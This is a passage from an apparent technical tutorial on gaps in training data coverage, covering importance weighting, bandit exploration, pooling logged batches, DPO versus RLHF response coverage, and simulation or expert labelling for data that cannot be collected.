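Fang and colleagues' *generalized importance weighting* is a training method based on the same division of labour. It needs a small labelled sample from deployment as well as the large training set, but nobody has to know in advance which inputs the training set lacks.

1. Train a network briefly on the training data, and use one of its hidden layers to turn each input into a list of numbers.
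2. Fit a one-class detector to the lists for the training inputs, and use it to split the deployment sample into covered and uncovered examples.
3. Estimate the covered share α as the fraction of the deployment sample in the covered group.
4. Estimate weights for the training examples by comparing them with the covered deployment examples alone.
5. Train the network to minimise

α × (weighted average training loss) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the uncovered deployment examples).

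The comparison in step 4 has to leave out the uncovered examples, or the covered share, α, is counted twice. For the road images, α is 0.7. Weights estimated from the covered images alone give the earlier error of 7.1% for day and dusk. With a night error of 20%, the correct total is 0.7 × 7.1% + 0.3 × 20% = 11%. The original weights of 0.5 and 1.5 already include the factor of 0.7, so multiplying by α again would shrink the covered term from 5% to 3.5% and give a total of 9.5%. The formula that Fang and colleagues print for their ideal objective contains this error, but their practical algorithm avoids it by estimating the weights from the covered examples only.

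They tested the method on three image collections:

- **MNIST:** The network tells odd digits from even ones. It trains on the digits 0 to 3 and meets 0 to 9 in deployment, or 2 to 9 in a version with partial overlap.
- **Color-MNIST:** The network names the digit. All the training digits are red, while deployment has equal shares of red, green and blue.
- **CIFAR-20:** The network sorts photographs into 20 groups, such as fish or trees. Each group has five classes, and the training data contain two of them.

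The deployment sample had two images per digit for the first two collections and ten per class for CIFAR-20. The table gives deployment accuracy. "Contrastive" is an older method that also trains on the deployment labels and teaches the network to represent images with the same label similarly.

| Test | Deployment sample only | Ordinary weighting | Contrastive | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
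| MNIST, deployment wider | 78.9% | 80.5% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, partial overlap | 79.9% | 75.1% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| Color-MNIST | 31.2% | 39.5% | 80.1% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-20 | 28.6% | 55.8% | 60.9% | 59.7% |

Ordinary weighting scores 39.5% on Color-MNIST, close to the 40% that a network would score by classifying every red digit correctly and guessing the rest. This method uses the deployment sample only to set the weights, so the network never trains on a green or blue digit.

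The weights have little effect in these tests. Fang and colleagues created each gap by removing some kinds of image and leaving the rest in proportion, so the correct weight is the same for every training image, or zero for digits that deployment lacks. The gain over ordinary weighting therefore comes from the second term of the objective, which uses the new labels directly. In further tests, the training data also had wrong labels or unbalanced classes, and generalized weighting outperformed every other method tested. On CIFAR-20 with 40% of the labels wrong, it scored 45.5% and the next best method scored 43.3%.

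The detector easily separated covered from uncovered images because their scores formed two distinct peaks. To test the effect of a worse split, Fang and colleagues moved random deployment examples into the wrong group, using MNIST with 20% label noise.

| Share of the group moved | Uncovered treated as covered | Covered treated as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
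| 30% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

A developer who is unsure whether the training data covers a dark dusk image should treat it as uncovered. If the image is in fact covered, it still contributes its own label, so the objective becomes noisier but stays roughly right. Putting an uncovered image in the covered group removes it from the loss and shifts its share of the weight to other kinds of training images.

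The method assumes that the deployment sample comes from exactly the distribution the classifier will be used on, and Fang and colleagues add that the sample cannot be very small. They also used the same uncovered examples for training and validation, and they warn that this can hide overfitting. A network that memorised the 100 night images would make no errors on them, so the developer needs separate night images to measure the error after training.

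### Keeping every action possible

A company that records its own decisions can prevent some gaps in its data. If the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least c, no importance weight can exceed 1/c, whatever the target policy is.

Suppose a music service has 100 songs and picks one uniformly at random for 5% of its visitors. Each song then has a probability of at least 0.0005, which caps the weights at 2,000. If visitors play 30% of the usual recommendations but only 5% of the random ones, the random picks lower the overall rate from 30% to 28.75%. Picking randomly for only 2.5% of visitors would halve that drop but double the cap to 4,000.

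In one experiment in Kato and Kaneko's *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020), the logging policy takes the action it currently rates best 80% of the time and divides the rest equally among the others. For a dataset with 26 possible actions, each of the others gets 0.8%, so importance weights are capped at 125. But a target policy that always chose a different action from the one the logging policy rated best would match only about 12 of the 1,500 records. Its estimate would be right on average but very noisy.

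Developers can plan a labelling budget the same way. If 10% of the labelled road images were taken at night, night images get a weight of 3 for this customer and at most 10 for any other.

### Exploring only what the logs lack

Random exploration wastes effort on actions that the logs already cover well. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes exploring only the other actions. It assumes that each action's average reward is a linear function of the visitor's features, with separate coefficients for each action, so records of one action can't be used to estimate the reward of another.

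For each visitor, the first algorithm uses the logs to predict the reward of every well-documented action. It scores every other action at the highest reward consistent with the data so far, so an untried action starts with a high score that drops only if the observed rewards are low. If the top-scoring action is well documented, the algorithm relies on the prediction; otherwise it tries the action and collects a real reward. A second version also skips the trial if the logs already contain a choice for the same visitor that looks at least as good.

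In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them well documented, the second version needed about 20% as many trials as an algorithm that ignored the logs. This test was generous, because Tran-The and colleagues used the true reward functions for the 12 documented actions, with a little noise added, instead of estimating them from data. Three real classification datasets had too little data to learn the documented actions that accurately, and the first version did about as well as the algorithm that ignored the logs. The second version still had the lowest error, and a policy restricted to tried actions did worst on all three datasets.

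The logs can also lead these algorithms to wrong predictions. Neither version updates its predictions for the well-documented actions, so any error in those predictions persists however long the system runs.

### Pooling batches with different gaps

Sometimes several datasets together cover everything, though no single one does. Kato and Kaneko give the example of a system that chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3 in one period and among 1, 2 and 4 in the next. Data from one period alone is not enough to evaluate a policy that uses both 3 and 4.

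Kato and Kaneko's estimator separately estimates each action's contribution to the target policy's reward in every batch where that action was possible, then averages those estimates. Action 3's contribution comes from the first period, action 4's from the second, and those of actions 1 and 2 from both. Each action needs a batch in which its weights are bounded. Kato and Kaneko prove that the estimate's distribution approaches a bell curve as the batches grow, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. However, every logging policy in their benchmark experiments kept all the actions possible, so those experiments do not test the case where batches must be pooled to cover every action.

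Pooling assumes that the mix of visitors and their reactions to each action stay the same from batch to batch. If the first period was December and action 3 was a Christmas song, its plays from that period provide little evidence of how visitors would react to it in March. Similarly, the road-image developer could add night images from another city only if the classifier is wrong equally often at night in both cities.

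### Coverage of responses in language-model training

Language-model developers face a version of this choice when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and training makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then generates new responses during training, and the reward model scores them.

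Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the two through the ratio

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model it started from, x is a prompt and y is a response. This is an importance weight for responses. They prove that DPO needs the ratio to be bounded for every model that training could produce. Reinforcement learning needs a bound only for models that stay close to the reference, as long as the reward model's scores are also bounded.

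A version of their counterexample, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third, and people like the first two equally. DPO's loss depends only on how much the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses has changed from the reference model. A model that gives the three responses 50%, 50% and 0% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. The comparisons don't rule out the second model, even though it produces a response that nobody has judged 90% of the time.

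Reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes, so the third response would appear in the samples. A penalty for moving away from the reference model would then push that response's probability back down. Nobody labels the new samples, so they don't show whether people would like the third response. This is more like limiting untried actions in a recommender system than filling a gap in the data.

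Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, using fresh unlabelled responses. With a summarisation model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, up from 44.4%, and the model's distance from the reference model fell by more than a quarter. The results were still below those published for full reinforcement learning.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a version of DPO that collects fresh labels in rounds. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and the model trains on the comparisons. Each round brings the model closer to the target model, so the next batch contains more of the responses the target would produce.

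They prove how much this saves in a simplified setting where preferences depend linearly on known features. Let C measure how badly the starting model covers the target, R the largest possible distance between them, and ε the error allowed. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

- fixed data from the starting model: C / ε²
- fresh data in each round: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R / ε).

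With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first figure is a million and the second is about 46,000. Both still depend on C, because the first round of samples has to come from the starting model. If that model never produces a particular response, sampling from it will never collect a label for that response.

Kim and colleagues therefore also propose drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to cover all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the requirement no longer depends on C. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) has the same goal but uses a bonus in the training objective that encourages the model to try unfamiliar responses.

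Kim and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B used a reward model as the labeller. They measured the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. This share rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round of fresh data, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. It was 41.3% after three passes over fixed data.

But a model's own responses are not always the best ones to label. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three small models either on an existing set of response pairs or on pairs the models generated themselves. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one round.

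| Model | Before | Existing pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After Zephyr had trained on the existing pairs, a second round on its own pairs raised its score to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after another round on the existing pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model should train on diverse responses first and good ones later. That fits the coverage argument, since a weak model seldom produces the responses that would teach it most. They devised the two stages to explain these results, but they report that the pattern also holds for Qwen and Pythia models.

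Fresh labels cost money too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that training with them requires a human or a reward model to be available throughout. Its compromise is to generate one batch of the model's own responses before training and mix it with existing data.

All of this concerns the responses to a given prompt. The theorems of Song and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues assume that training and evaluation prompts come from the same fixed distribution, so training covers every evaluation prompt. If the training prompts include no questions about medicine, generating more responses to the other prompts does not fill that gap. The developer has to find medical prompts, just as the road-image developer has to find night images.

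### When nobody can collect the data

Some data is missing because collecting it would be dangerous or impossible. A hospital cannot give patients with severe kidney disease a drug that may harm them to complete its records, and a car company cannot send pedestrians in front of moving cars at night. Nobody could have collected lung scans of COVID-19 patients before 2019.

If another hospital prescribes the drug in severe cases, its records can help fill the gap, provided that similar patients respond alike in both places, the same assumption made when pooling batches. A cautious trial can also provide the missing data by starting with patients whose disease is only slightly worse than that of patients already treated, and stopping if complications rise.

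Simulation replaces the missing inputs with artificial ones. The road-image developer could darken labelled day images until they look like night. The pedestrians stay where they were, so the labels remain correct. The estimate then assumes that the classifier has the same error rate on darkened images as on real night images. If the two rates differ by at most 5 percentage points, the estimated deployment risk is off by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, but the existing data cannot confirm the 5-point limit. The developer can darken day images to dusk level and check whether the error rate is about 10%, as it is on real dusk images. A simulator that fails this test is no use for night images, and one that passes may still leave out headlight glare or sensor noise that appears only in deeper darkness. Kutasov and colleagues' fictional dilemmas for language models rest on a similar assumption,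 that a model acts the same way in a story as in a real situation.

Expert labelling works only if experts can tell the correct label from the image. For night images they mostly can, and occasional random mistakes change the measured error only slightly. If the classifier's true night error is 20% and the labellers mislabel a random 5% of images, the measured error is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23%. Mistakes that the labellers share with the classifier distort the measurement more. If the labellers instead miss the pedestrians in half of the images that the classifier gets wrong, and label every other image correctly, the measured error is 10%.

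A kidney specialist can only forecast how the untreated patients would have fared on the drug, perhaps from how it leaves the body, because those patients never took it. If the specialist forecasts that between 20% and 60% of the severe patients would have complications, the rate for all patients lies between 11% and 23%. This range is narrower than the earlier 5% to 35%, but it is only as reliable as the forecast.
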